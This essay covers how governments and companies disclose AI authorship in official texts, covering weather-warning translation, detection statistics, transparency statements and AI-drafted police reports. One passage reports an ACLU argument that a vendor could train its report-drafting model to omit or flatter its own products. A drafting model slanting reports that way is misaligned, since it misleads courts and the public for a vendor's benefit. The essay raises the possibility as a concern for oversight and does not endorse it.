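# Disclosing AI authorship in official text: governments, companies, trust and accountability

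## Who speaks in an official text

An official text is any text that a public body or a company publishes or sends in its own name, such as a press release, a tax letter or a storm warning. The people named on these texts often did not write them. Officials draft ministers' letters, and press officers draft the quotations that chief executives approve. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) have taken over some of this drafting. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimates that the share of AI-assisted text in United Nations press releases rose from 3.1% to 10.1% over the first three quarters of 2023 and reached 13.7% by the third quarter of 2024. These are statistical estimates across many releases, so they cannot show which ones a model helped to write.

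People disagree about whether institutions should disclose AI authorship, in what form, and how disclosure affects trust and accountability. Legislators have begun to write rules on disclosure, and researchers have run experiments on it. Much of the disagreement comes from the more basic question of who is speaking when an institution publishes any text.

### A storm warning, from radar to release

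Forecasters at the National Weather Service (NWS), the US government's weather agency, aim to produce a tornado warning in under two minutes. The NWS training course *Storm-Based Warning Fundamentals* gives ten steps for doing this. Before the first step, forecasters have already analysed the storm and decided what kind of warning to issue and what size of hail to include. They then open a program called WarnGen, choose the type of warning and check how long it will run (most offices default to 30 minutes for a tornado and 45 for a severe thunderstorm). They mark the storm on the radar image, track its motion and adjust the outline of the area at risk. They use menus to select the basis for the warning (such as radar or a spotter's report), the hazards, and one or two instructions to the public.

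The forecaster then clicks a button and the software creates the text. The forecaster reads it through for common errors: a warning that cites radar when a spotter reported the tornado, a missing town, more than 12 counties, or a storm moving at an implausible speed. Finally, the forecaster replaces the placeholder at the bottom with a name, initials or a number, or leaves the sign-off blank, and sends the warning.

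WarnGen assembled the sentences from stock wording, so the forecaster did not compose them. It is still clear who is warning whom, because a trained person decided there was a danger, knew what the text should contain, and checked that it did.

The Spanish version of the same warning begins with automated translation. In the workflow presented in *NWS AI Translation* (Bozeman, 2024), the release of the English text triggers a script that extracts the wording, sends it to a translation system from the company LILT, adds a legal disclaimer to the result, emails it to local contacts and emergency managers, and posts it on a public website. *From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes through the system. On the slower one, bilingual staff correct the model's draft, and a second reviewer marks each sentence as checked. During a pilot in Puerto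 Rico, forecasters then had an hour to edit the text before it went out. Urgent warnings can take the faster route, where the model reuses sentences that people have already approved, generates new ones where it finds no match, and nobody reads the result before it is published. If a reader clicks a thumbs-down icon, a human reviewer looks at the translation afterwards.

The case for doing this is strong. An estimated 26 million people in the United States have limited ability to understand English, according to *Weather Safety* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO. In the Puerto Rico pilot, translating a tropical cyclone advisory took five to seven minutes, including a forecaster's check, down from 45 minutes to an hour. By December 2025 about a quarter of the forecast offices were taking part, with translations into five languages. The National Hurricane Center has officially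 issued AI-translated Spanish advisories since the 2025 season, the Illinois News Bureau reported.

Lawyers at the agency's parent body, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), approved the disclaimer. It tells readers that a translation program processed the text automatically, that the text may contain omissions and errors, and that the NWS cannot guarantee its accuracy. It ends, "If there is any doubt, the English text is always the authorized version." This is awkward because the Spanish text is for people who cannot easily read English. Besides disclosing automation, the disclaimer separately limits how far the NWS vouches for the text.

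### The chain from draft to signature

An official text usually takes days to produce and involves several offices. A drafter writes it, subject experts review it, and it then goes through a legal check and sign-off, where a person with authority approves it for release. Finally, it goes to whoever's name appears at the bottom. For a storm warning, this process takes two minutes, and one person does most of it.

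The US State Department's *Correspondence Handbook* defines the drafter as the "person who actually composes written material in the form of official correspondence", which would have seemed uncontroversial when it appeared. Under UK government instructions for letters from the public, a workflow manager passes each letter to a case owner, who prepares a reply for an official or a minister to sign. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Publications and Multimedia Clearances* (2016) covers brochures, fact sheets and reports. The originating office obtains review by subject experts and, where appropriate, by the agency's lawyers. The agency's communications staff typically take five to ten business days to clear the plan. Newsworthy or controversial material also needs review at department level, which can take several weeks. At the technology company Samsara, an internal guide called *Press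 Releases* requires the legal team to review every press release before publication.

The US State Department's *Action and Clearance Procedures* show most clearly that clearance is meant to make someone responsible for each check and each omission. One office owns each document and obtains clearance from every office with a substantial interest in it. A clearing officer agrees by marking "ok" beside their own name; a note reading "Info" does not count. If an office dissents and nobody can resolve the difference, the document goes to a superior along with the dissent. In an emergency, the responsible bureau may skip clearance, but it takes responsibility for doing so.

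A language model can enter at any of these points, and the consequences differ a good deal:

- It can write the first draft. In 2025 the NWS was building a prototype, described in the National Weather Service's *Automating Draft Local Storm Reports (LSRs) using Generative AI* (2025), that would draft reports of storm damage from news, social media and messages between emergency managers. A forecaster would turn the draft into the final report.
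- It can help with parts of a document that people then rework. The cover of a NOAA strategy paper by Du, Fu and colleagues (2026), *Office of Modeling and Development (OMD) AI/ML Modeling Strategy (2026-2031)*, has a statement that generative AI assisted with the manuscript and that people reviewed and extensively edited its contributions.
- It can do some of the checking, if a busy lawyer or expert asks a model to summarise a draft or look for mistakes in it. The name on the clearance page would look the same either way.
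- It can act after sign-off, as in the automatic translations, where every human check applies to a text that the Spanish reader never sees.

When a model drafts an official text, the later checks remain in place. But those checks developed around human drafters, who generally know where their facts came from and can tell a lawyer who asks.

### What a language model does, and why it invents facts

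A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes a letter by adding one prediction at a time until the letter is complete. Further training makes the output more helpful and the model better at following instructions. Many products also let the model search the web or consult documents, which helps, but the basic procedure has no step that checks whether a sentence is true. A model learns grammar and official tone very well because they follow regular patterns, but the date a particular regulation came into force can't be inferred from such patterns.

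*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations, or plausible false statements, to two causes. The first is initial training. If nothing in the data separates a true statement from a false one of the same form, a model that learns to produce likely text will sometimes produce the false one. The second is how developers measure progress. Most tests, like exams with no penalty for wrong answers, give a model that guesses a higher score than one that admits uncertainty.

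*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (July 2026) describes a mechanism that is particularly relevant to official writing. According to its analysis, a model's inference starts from how often names and tasks occurred, separately and together, in its training text. A very common association can then override the right answer even when the evidence in the request supports it. For example, if an official gives a model notes on a small town's new flood grant, the draft could be well written but contain the eligibility rules of a much better-known national scheme.

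Errors like these have reached the public. An NWS map made with AI showed invented towns in Idaho, including one called "Whata Bod" (Idaho Business Review, *‘Whata Bod’*, 2026). The map was an image rather than text, but the failure is of the same kind. Governments have also published documents with made-up citations, and *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects several examples.

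Errors in AI-written text are hard for reviewers to catch because nothing looks missing. A junior official who does not know a figure will usually leave a blank or ask a colleague, but a model may make one up in a sentence that reads as smoothly as the accurate ones. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues raise the same problem about translation, where a fluent text can hide that part of the original is missing. Checking spelling and tone will not catch these errors.

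### Animator, author and principal

In his essay "Footing", reprinted in *Forms of Talk* (1981), the sociologist Erving Goffman argued that the word "speaker" combines three roles. The animator utters the words, the author chooses them, and the principal is the one whose position they state and whom they commit. In casual conversation, one person fills all three roles. Goodwin (2004), in *Participation*, gives an official example in which three people fill them. A press secretary talks, a speech writer has chosen the words, and the head of state is socially responsible for them.

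| Text | Animator | Author | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister's speech, drafted by staff | The minister | Officials, with the minister's changes | The minister |
| Minister's speech, drafted by a model | The minister | The model, with whoever instructed it and edited the draft | The minister |
| Storm warning in English | The systems that transmit it | The forecaster, with the people who wrote the stock wording | The NWS |
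| Automatic Spanish translation | The script and the website | The translation model | The NWS, within the limits of its disclaimer |

Writing for a principal is an ordinary skill in government. *Working with Ministers* (Jary and Bryant-Smith, 2015), a handbook for British civil servants, has whole chapters on drafting ministers' letters, speeches and answers to parliamentary questions. A minister who reads out a speech drafted by civil servants is its animator and principal, but mostly not its author.

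If a model writes the speech, only the author changes in Goffman's scheme. The words commit the minister exactly as they did before, and Parliament and the press can hold the minister to them. On this scheme, it is defensible to see AI drafting as just another form of ghostwriting.

"Principal" has two meanings in the table. The EMCA Wiki, a reference site for researchers who study conversation, defines the principal as the person whose ideas, beliefs or sentiments the words express. Goodwin defines it as the party responsible for the words. These are usually the same person, but they may differ when a minister delivers a speech without having read it first. A staff member who drafts the speech is at least trying to put the minister's view into words, and can explain a sentence, say where a number came from, or refuse to write something. If a model produced the draft from a one-line request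 and nobody read it closely, the minister is still responsible for the speech, but the beliefs in it may belong to no one. How much this matters depends on what happened between the draft and the signature, which the audience cannot see.

### Which texts are at issue

The problem arises for all texts issued in an institution's name, but the stakes depend on what readers do with them. People act at once on a warning. A letter to a citizen may settle a claim or a complaint. A rule binds even people who never read it. Former US officials warned in August 2026 that courts may overturn actions that agencies have taken with AI's help, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' notice *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). Investors risk money on a company's reports, and securities law can make the company liable for false ones. Press releases and policy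 reports are less binding on their publishers, but journalists and other officials repeat their claims.

Staff can use AI without producing an official text, for example when an official asks a chatbot to explain a statute or tidy up private notes. US archive rules now make a similar distinction, and agencies need not keep records of AI use for "personal convenience" (Will (2026), in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*). Once the chatbot's wording goes into a letter on headed paper, it becomes part of an official text, however the official regarded it at the time. Irish government departments distinguish by type of output, so civil servants may use certain AI tools but may not use AI to generate answers to members of parliament or the media (Hosford (2026), in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*).

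Some text does not count as official even though it appears under an institution's name. During Hurricane Beryl in 2024, Facebook's automatic translation turned a correct Spanish post by the National Hurricane Center into faulty English, in which "storm surge" became "cyclonic dizziness". Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues report that readers responded with alarm and with jokes. The Center had neither written nor approved the translation, but to someone scrolling past, the words appeared to be the Center's.

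Four questions come out of these cases:

- What counts as AI authorship? WarnGen has long assembled warnings from stock phrases, and a model that translates an approved text does something different again from one that drafts a speech from a single line.
- What does disclosure consist of? The NWS attaches a notice to each translation and Du and colleagues put a sentence on a cover. An institution could also publish one general account of how it uses AI.
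- What does disclosure do to trust? A notice might prompt a reader to check a doubtful phrase, or to ignore a warning that was perfectly accurate.
- Who answers for the text when it is wrong, particularly where the institution has said in advance that it cannot guarantee the wording?

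## What it means to say that AI wrote a text

The WarnGen program supplies nearly all the wording of a tornado warning, yet few people would say that it wrote the warning. The verb "write" covers several jobs, which causes little confusion when people do all of them. When a language model does some of them, "AI wrote this" can mean anything from correcting a comma to producing a bulletin that nobody read before it was issued.

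### Four contributions

Producing an official text involves deciding what to say (such as that a claim fails or that people should leave their homes), finding the supporting facts, choosing the words, and approving the result for release. Goffman's "author" is whoever chooses the words, so his scheme has no separate place for the person who finds the facts. That gap matters with language models, which can write good prose while getting the facts wrong, for instance by inventing a citation.

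Six cases show how the work can divide. The first five run roughly from the least AI involvement to the most.

| Text | Deciding what to say | Finding the facts | Choosing the words | Approving the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter with corrected grammar | Person | Person | Person, with small changes by the model | Person |
| Translation of an approved text | Person | Person | Model | Person for the original; for the translation, only if someone checks it |
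| Summary of a human report | Person, but the model picks what to keep | Person | Model | Person |
| Draft from bullet points | Person in outline, model in detail | Person, plus whatever the model adds | Model | Person |
| Fully automatic bulletin | Whoever set up the system | Model or data feed | Model | Nobody, for the individual text |
| Text altered by AI after sign-off | Person | Person | Person, then model | Person, for an earlier version |

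Grammar correction is usually harmless, but a model that tidies a benefits letter can change the decision it states, for example by turning "you may be entitled" into "you are entitled".

In a translation the model picks every word, but translation ranks low as AI authorship because the content already exists and a bilingual reviewer can compare the two versions line by line. A summary also starts from facts that people found, but the model chooses which ones to include. A summary of an inquiry report could be accurate in every sentence and still omit the one finding that embarrasses the ministry, and a reviewer who read only the summary would not know it was missing.

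Using AI to draft text from bullet points calls for more care. Suppose a council official gives a model the date, address and reason for a library closure and gets back 500 words. The apology, the promise of a consultation and the sentence about nearby libraries all came from the model, and some of them may commit the council to things it never discussed.

No one works on the individual issues of a fully automatic bulletin, such as an hourly flood notice that a model writes from river gauge readings. People made the decisions about it once, when they set up the system.

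A text that AI alters after approval does not fit on this scale. The change may be small, as when a publishing tool shortens a headline, but the public no longer sees the version that was approved. The timing also matters in law, because the EU's labelling rule depends on whether a person has reviewed the text.

Two terms cover most cases. AI-generated text is text whose wording a language model mainly produced, regardless of any later checking. AI-assisted text is text that a person wrote and a model edited, translated, shortened or partly drafted. The draft from bullet points and the automatic bulletin are AI-generated, and the other four are normally AI-assisted. Both terms classify texts by wording alone. This is a limitation, but wording is the only one of the four contributions that an outsider can examine.

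### What a yes-or-no label leaves out

Even if each contribution came entirely from a person or entirely from a model, there would be 16 possible combinations, which a yes-or-no label sorts into two groups. Under a strict rule, the corrected letter and the unread flood notice both get a "yes". Readers tend to assume that a label means full automation, so the person who wrote the letter loses credit for it.

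The opposite mistake, overlooking AI's role in a text, is harder to see because a model can influence what it says without leaving a trace in the wording. For example, an official may ask a chatbot which of two policies is better, accept its answer, and write the memo alone.

*GovChat*, a study of chatbot logs from American governments, suggests that this is common. The study used public records requests to collect 3,216 chat threads from 2023 to 2026, covering 15 state and local jurisdictions in Texas, California, Washington, Georgia and Minnesota. Officials used the chatbots for policy analysis in 651 threads (about a fifth), contracting in 508 and public outreach in 319, as well as for ordinary office work such as drafting emails. Policy analysis, the largest of these uses, comes before anyone starts writing for the public. The proportions may differ in governments outside this sample.

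The researchers also found that 19% of the legal citations in the chatbots' answers were wrong, and that officials sometimes left value judgements to the model. If an official copies one of those wrong citations into a sentence of their own, the sentence is human-written by any test of style, even though the error came from a model.

A fuller disclosure would describe what the model did. Kretschmer (2026) opens *On AI Disclosures* with such a disclosure, stating that he used a model to find examples and legal precedents, recall words he could only define, and help with the bibliography, but wrote all the text himself. A yes-or-no label would have put his essay in the same group as one that a model wrote from a one-line prompt. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes that mathematicians, as a general rule, disclose AI use by function, listing tasks such as literature retrieval,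 proof repair and drafting. He thinks public disclosures should normally describe what the tools did instead of advertising a product.

### Ways of crediting AI

Both proposals come from mathematical research, where the question of credit is urgent. The research group Epoch AI counts how many new mathematics papers acknowledge AI. Abrishami reports in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* that the share rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. The gap between 25% and 6% reflects the same problem, since a count of papers that "used AI" includes both those that used it to polish the language and those that used it to find the proof.

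There are three main answers to whose name goes on such a paper. OpenAI signs as a company. Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) reserves credit and responsibility for humans and asks authors to add a section disclosing the tools they used. More than 2,600 people have signed it, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it.

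A company signature identifies who is responsible for the paper, but not whether a person or a model found the argument, or which employees understand it. Naming the model gives readers more information about where the work came from, but Claude cannot be sued, dismissed or made to issue a correction. It is also not always obvious which person should be named instead. When a reader of the blog Computational Complexity (2026) suggested crediting whoever wrote the prompt, another pointed out that AI had generated the prompt too.

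The Declaration's case depends on keeping credit and responsibility together. It describes authors as people who "take credit for their discovery and assume responsibility for their correctness", and it holds only the human authors responsible for any AI-assisted result. Some mathematicians declined to sign because they think an AI system that generates a valid proof could, in certain circumstances, deserve authorship. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, a newsletter post that answers them, defends human-only authorship as a political position rather than deducing it from the concept of an author. That seems right, because if an author is whoever produced the argument, a model can be one. The Declaration's case is stronger on responsibility, because a human name, unlike a model's, identifies someone who can be held responsible.

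Only part of this debate applies to official text. There is little credit to protect, because a press officer gets no public credit for a good paragraph. A ministry already puts its own name on everything it publishes, as OpenAI does, and readers learn nothing about AI from that. Naming a model as author would be informative, but might suggest that the ministry does not stand behind the text. Disclosure by function suits official text best. For example, "a model drafted this notice from our engineers' report, and a named officer checked it" covers all four contributions. This kind of disclosure also demands more of the institution, which has to know how each text was produced.

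### How to estimate AI's share of many texts

Few institutions publish that information, so researchers estimate AI use from style. Liang and colleagues, whose *Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* supplied the United Nations estimates, treat a large collection of texts as a mixture. If *a* is the share of AI text, then for any word:

observed rate = (1 − *a*) × human rate + *a* × AI rate

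Suppose a marker word, meaning one that models favour, appears in 2% of human sentences, 10% of AI sentences and 3.6% of the sentences in the collection. If *a* is the share of the collection's sentences that are AI text, then 3.6 = 2(1 − *a*) + 10*a*, which gives *a* = 0.2, or a fifth. Researchers get the human rate from texts published before ChatGPT, and the AI rate by having models write comparable texts. In practice they use many words at once, so that no single word decides the result.

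The method assumes that the human rate has not changed. If officials had started using the marker word more often themselves, raising the human rate to 2.5%, the same 3.6% would give an *a* of about 0.15. Editing, by contrast, makes the estimate too low, as noted in the Scimex press release *Nearly a quarter of corporate press releases are probably written by AI*. People who rework a model's draft remove some of its typical wording.

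That press release accompanied the journal version of the work by Liang and colleagues in October 2025. It gave an average of 17% across the corporate and government writing they analysed, and included the statement that "AI wrote nearly a quarter of corporate press releases in 2024". The estimate was for a share of the text, not of the releases. The equation gives the same result whether a model wrote a quarter of the releases entirely or a quarter of every release.

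### Counts for governments, legislatures and companies

Newer work covers more kinds of official text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses two detectors, with a statistical correction for their errors, on 5.1 million pages from a public archive of the web. By August 2026, 5.8% of pages on .gov addresses, which belong to US public bodies, contained text that AI had generated or edited, up from 2.5% in early 2024. The figure for .com pages was 29.5%. The difference is partly due to the kinds of pages each group contains, but a gap of 19 percentage points remained when the researchers compared pages of similar length, language and prominence. Many government pages are older than ChatGPT, so the share among new ones is presumably higher.

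These figures depend heavily on method. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) found signs of AI authorship in about one in ten English-language pages in July 2026, and in over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. Visokay and colleagues put the share for English-only pages at 32.8% a month later. Pew used the detector that Visokay and colleagues relied on most, a free one from the company Pangram. The estimates probably differ because Visokay and colleagues adjusted for texts the detector missed, and because the two teams sampled differently and used different thresholds for counting a page as AI-written.

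In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran Pangram's commercial detector over 3,068 government documents from ten American and Chinese sources. In 2021 the share of text flagged as AI-written was close to zero in every source. By early 2026 it averaged 5% per document in the American sources and 7% in the Chinese ones, but the margins of error are too wide to tell which country's share is higher. The Chinese regulator that writes many of the country's rules on generative AI had the highest average, 13%. In the United States, essays in an army journal averaged 10%, while the detector found no sign of AI in releases from the White House science office, though that result rests on five documents from 2026. Pangram helped fund the research.

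Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, studied written statements to the UK Parliament and motions by members of the Swedish parliament. They trained a classifier on texts from before 2021 and on versions that models had written from summaries of those texts, much like a draft from bullet points. They then applied it in two ways:

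| Texts | Period | Flagged as a whole | At least one paragraph flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK written statements | 2021 | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| UK written statements | January to April 2026 | 2.1% | 15.5% |
| Swedish motions | 2021–22 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| Swedish motions | 2025–26 | 6.5% | 9.4% |

The early figures are false positives, because ChatGPT did not exist yet, and they suggest roughly how much to subtract from the later ones. The UK result for 2026 is 15% if one AI paragraph is enough to count a statement as AI-written, and 2% if it is not. The researchers also searched the texts for chatbot names and related terms, checked the matches by hand, and found no disclosure of AI use.

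Unspaced em dashes are a cruder sign of AI writing, because models use them freely while American press style calls for spaces. Czuma (2026), in *the em—dash em—beds in Congress*, counted them in 146,239 press releases from the offices of members of the US Congress. The rate was 0.10 to 0.12 per 1,000 characters from 2021 to 2024 and rose to 0.22 in 2025. It also nearly doubled in the 224 offices that published in every year, so new members do not explain the rise, though staff turnover after the 2024 election might explain part of it. Czuma calls the result exploratory because too many place-and-date headings remained in the cleaned texts to meet the study's preregistered standard.

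The business weekly Barron's searched corporate press releases, regulatory filings and transcripts of analysts' calls for a stock sentence pattern ("It's not just a ___, it's a ___"). Use of the pattern doubled twice in a row starting in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Corporate America's favorite ChatGPT phrase doubled twice since 2024*. The count shows a change in corporate style, but it can't show what share of the text models wrote.

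### Why an estimate cannot convict a single text

In the worked example, AI wrote 200 of the 1,000 sentences and people wrote the other 800. The marker word appears in 20 of the AI sentences and 16 of the human ones. Someone who accused a writer of using AI whenever the word appeared would be wrong 16 times out of 36, and would miss 180 of the 200 AI sentences. The estimate that AI wrote 20% of the sentences is still sound, because it depends only on the totals.

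The same is true of dashes in congressional releases. About 13% of releases from 2021 to 2023 had at least one dash, compared with 24.8% in 2025. Even if models caused the entire increase, more than half of the 2025 releases with a dash would have had one anyway.

Detectors use far more than one word, and they do classify individual texts. How much to trust a result depends on how common AI text is among the texts checked. If 100 of 1,000 official statements are AI-generated, a detector that catches 90% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones will flag 90 statements correctly and 9 wrongly (1% of 900). If only 20 of the statements are AI-generated, the same detector will flag 18 correctly and about 10 wrongly, so more than a third of the statements it flags were written by people.

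The best commercial detectors now do much better than that. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) cites an independent test in which Pangram wrongly flagged 0.08% of human texts. At that rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than one of the 900 human statements on average. Visokay and colleagues ran a newer version, Pangram 4, on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, and it flagged two. These results considerably weaken the common objection that detectors mostly accuse innocent people, at least for Pangram and ordinary prose. Pangram did miss some AI texts, though, and caught only about 71% of those in a set of non-English samples.

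Visokay and colleagues set Pangram's free detector to flag 1% of human text in a standard test, but on real web pages from before 2022 it flagged 4.5% of those in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. This is a problem for public bodies, which use a lot of standard wording and often publish in two languages. At a rate of 28.5%, the detector would falsely flag about 256 of the 900 human statements. It also caught only 72% of fully AI-generated English texts and 36% of non-English ones.

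Text that people and models write together is harder to classify. Visokay and colleagues tested 258 essays and scientific texts that people had co-written with current models. The free Pangram detector flagged 94% of them, while Binoculars, a detector based on how predictable the wording is, flagged 34%. The model had written about three-quarters of the words in the typical text. A grammar check changes far fewer words, so these results don't show how the detectors would treat a letter that AI had only corrected. Human readers aren't a reliable alternative, since several of the studies that Suvanto and colleagues review found that they identified AI text only slightly better than chance.

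An accusation of using AI can do harm before anyone establishes whether it is true. In October 2026, days after awarding the Caine Prize for African Writing, the organisers put the winning story under review because a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of its text as AI-generated. The writer denies using AI. Atkinson and O'Bryan, whose own method relies on a detector, advise researchers to report overall trends and uncertainty and to avoid confident claims about single documents.

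A correct flag also doesn't show how AI was used. Pangram labels some articles "mixed", and the newspaper researchers note that they cannot infer from this label what AI did in them. A flagged ministerial statement might be the minister's own text, heavily edited by a model, or a model's draft that the minister barely read. Only the office that issued the statement can say which, provided someone there kept a record.

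## Labels, general statements and records: the forms disclosure takes

An office that has recorded how it produced a text can share that information in several ways, some of which reach hardly anyone. A council might print a line at the foot of a letter, publish a web page about its use of AI, or keep the model's draft in case an auditor asks for it. People call all of these disclosure, but they differ in what they reveal, who learns it, when, and whether the information concerns one text or the whole institution.

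| Form | What it reveals | Who can see it | When | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item label | That AI generated or helped to write the text, and sometimes how | Every reader | With the text | One text |
| Institution-wide statement | How the institution describes its use of AI | Anyone who looks for it | At any time after publication | The whole institution |
| Public register | Which AI systems the institution runs, and why | Anyone who looks for it | At any time after publication | The whole institution, system by system |
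| Retained drafts and logs | What the model wrote, and who used it | People with a right of access, such as courts and auditors | Afterwards, on request | One text |
| Machine-readable mark | That an AI system produced the content | Anyone with the right detection software | For as long as the mark survives | One text or file |

A family reading a flood warning needs a one-line disclosure of AI authorship right away, while a defence lawyer can wait months but needs to see the actual draft.

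### General statements and registers

The Australian government requires most national departments and agencies to publish an AI transparency statement on their websites, under a policy issued in August 2024 and revised in December 2025. Defence and intelligence bodies are exempt. A standard sets out what the statements must contain and calls for plain language. In *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026) used the standard's requirements as the starting point for a list of ten topics, including why an agency uses AI, how this affects the public, how the agency monitors it and whom to contact.

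In November 2025 the researchers searched the websites of 173 agencies for the phrase "AI Transparency Statement", looking through the policy pages where a site had no search box. They found statements for 101 agencies and none for the other 72 (42%). They could have missed statements that a site's search box failed to return, but most members of the public would miss those too.

The median statement was 498 words long and required a college reading level. A language model also scored the statements for plain language, and none earned the point for simple words. The test was strict, since its examples of bureaucratic wording included "assess" and "prepare".

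All 101 statements covered compliance with regulations, but about a quarter contained nothing on how AI affects the public, and 59% did not define AI. The statements included 829 passages on compliance and 165 on effects on the public.

Readers can learn little from the statements about any particular letter or report. Agencies often promise that a human makes the final decision, but generally do not explain how that person checks the AI's work or how often they overrule it. The most commonly reported use is "workplace productivity", and many agencies name Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software. The same entry would cover staff using it to tidy up meeting notes or to draft policy.

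What an agency discloses also depends on how it defines AI. The Australian Taxation Office does not count rules-based analytics as AI, because such systems do not infer how to produce their outputs. By that reasoning, an agency would not have to mention a program like WarnGen.

Some statements contain firm commitments. Services Australia, which pays benefits, states that it does not use AI to process claims. This commitment is useful because, if it were false, a journalist with a leaked document could show that.

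A public register gives more detail about systems. *AI Output Disclosures* (2024), a report by NTIA, a US agency that advises on telecommunications policy, notes that US federal agencies had begun to list their uses of AI online, including low-risk ones. It also describes a UK programme for public bodies to publish information about their algorithmic tools, and a Texas law that required an inventory of the automated decision systems in state government.

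Registers of decision systems suit software that scores applicants or flags fraud. A chatbot that helps write thousands of letters might never appear in one, because it does not formally decide anything. When a register does include drafting tools, outsiders can learn which product an office uses. This makes public records requests, like those behind *GovChat*, much easier to write.

### Police reports and the missing first draft

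The importance of drafts is clearest in police reports, because lawyers and judges may examine every sentence and an officer may have to defend the report under oath.

The best-known drafting tool is Draft One, from Axon, a company that also makes Tasers and body cameras. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the steps. Five minutes after a recording ends, the officer can ask for a draft, and can add spoken or typed notes beforehand. The software writes the draft from an automatic transcript of the audio, leaving bracketed gaps where the recording lacked information. The officer fills these in, corrects the rest, and types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report and are willing to testify to its accuracy.

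In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported that Axon's Draft One saved neither the original draft nor any later version. An Axon product manager had said this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors. Without these drafts, nobody could later establish whether a "threatening gesture" described in a report was something the officer had seen or something the model had inferred from the audio.

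EFF's records requests showed that labels can also help an agency find its AI-drafted reports. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida put a notice on each AI-drafted report, so its staff could search for the words "draft one". They found more than 3,000 reports from December 2024 to March 2025. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, did not require a notice and could not produce a list.

Utah and California have passed laws on AI-drafted police reports. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect on 7 May 2025. California's SB 524 became law on 10 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB524* (2025), and is now section 13663 of the California Penal Code.

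| | Utah | California |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A disclaimer that the report contains AI-generated content | Fixed wording on each page or in the body of the text, with the name of every AI program used |
| Signature | The author certifies that they have read and reviewed the report for accuracy | The officer verifies that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct |
| First draft | No duty to keep it | The agency keeps it for as long as the report |
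| Log | No duty to keep one | The agency records who used AI, and any video and audio used, for as long as it keeps the report |
| Tools covered | Any generative AI | Tools that draft from camera recordings or an officer's dictation |

By signing, the author in Utah vouches for having checked the report, while the officer in California vouches for the facts themselves. Under California's law, a draft is not the officer's statement, so only the signed report commits the officer. In Goffman's terms, signing makes the officer the principal, whoever chose the words.

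California's definition of AI is narrower than Utah's. An officer who types notes into a general chatbot and asks it for a report appears to fall outside the California law but would have to add a disclaimer in Utah.

The California law forced a change in the product. When the governor signed it, EFF pointed out that police would need Axon to change Draft One, keep the drafts themselves, or stop using the tool. Axon's guide now describes a setting that keeps the original draft, but it is off by default. Agencies can also have drafts deleted automatically along with the related video. A Californian agency that did this would break the law if it kept its reports longer than its video, and the guide advises such agencies to leave automatic deletion off.

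With the setting on, a defence lawyer who gets access can compare the model's draft with the signed report and see what the officer changed. But Axon does not store the notes an officer adds before the draft, only the fact that the officer added some. If a sentence in the draft has no basis in the recording, the model may have invented it or the officer may have supplied it.

Retained drafts could also help to test an argument in Stanley's *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2026), written for the American Civil Liberties Union. He argues that companies selling drafting tools have an interest in what the reports contain, because they often sell other police technology too. A vendor could train its model to omit its own products from a report or describe them favourably. This is an argument from incentives, and a single report would rarely settle it, but a researcher with several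 hundred drafts and the matching recordings could look for a pattern. California requires reports to name the program, so readers there can at least identify which company's interests to consider.

Draft One also has optional safeguards against careless review. Police forces can have the software insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, which officers must remove before submitting the report. They can also require officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words. Knowing which of these settings a force used would give outsiders a better idea of what "reviewed by an officer" means there.

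A Utah bill, *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), would have required police agencies to publish their AI policies, including which safeguards they used and whether officers could bypass them. The Senate passed it 28–0, but it died in the House in March 2026, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

EFF reported that the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, would not accept police narratives written with AI's help. Grigg (2026) reported in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* that prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, emailed police agencies in November 2026 about disclosing AI use in written narratives.

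### Marks that only software can read

Labels and records rely on people to write notices and keep files. A machine-readable mark could avoid this, because the AI system adds it automatically. Both main kinds of mark work better for images than for plain text.

One form of disclosure is signed metadata, which is information about a file's origin, stored with the file and protected by a cryptographic signature. If someone alters the content without the signing key, the signature no longer matches. But according to the NTIA report, people can reproduce the content without the signature. This happens often with text. When an official copies three paragraphs from a chatbot into an email, for example, the metadata isn't copied with them.

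A watermark is a pattern in the content itself, so copying doesn't remove it. Software can watermark an image by slightly adjusting many of its millions of pixels without anyone noticing. In 2024 NTIA cited a Google DeepMind watermark for images that survived filters and compression, and judged text watermarks less mature.

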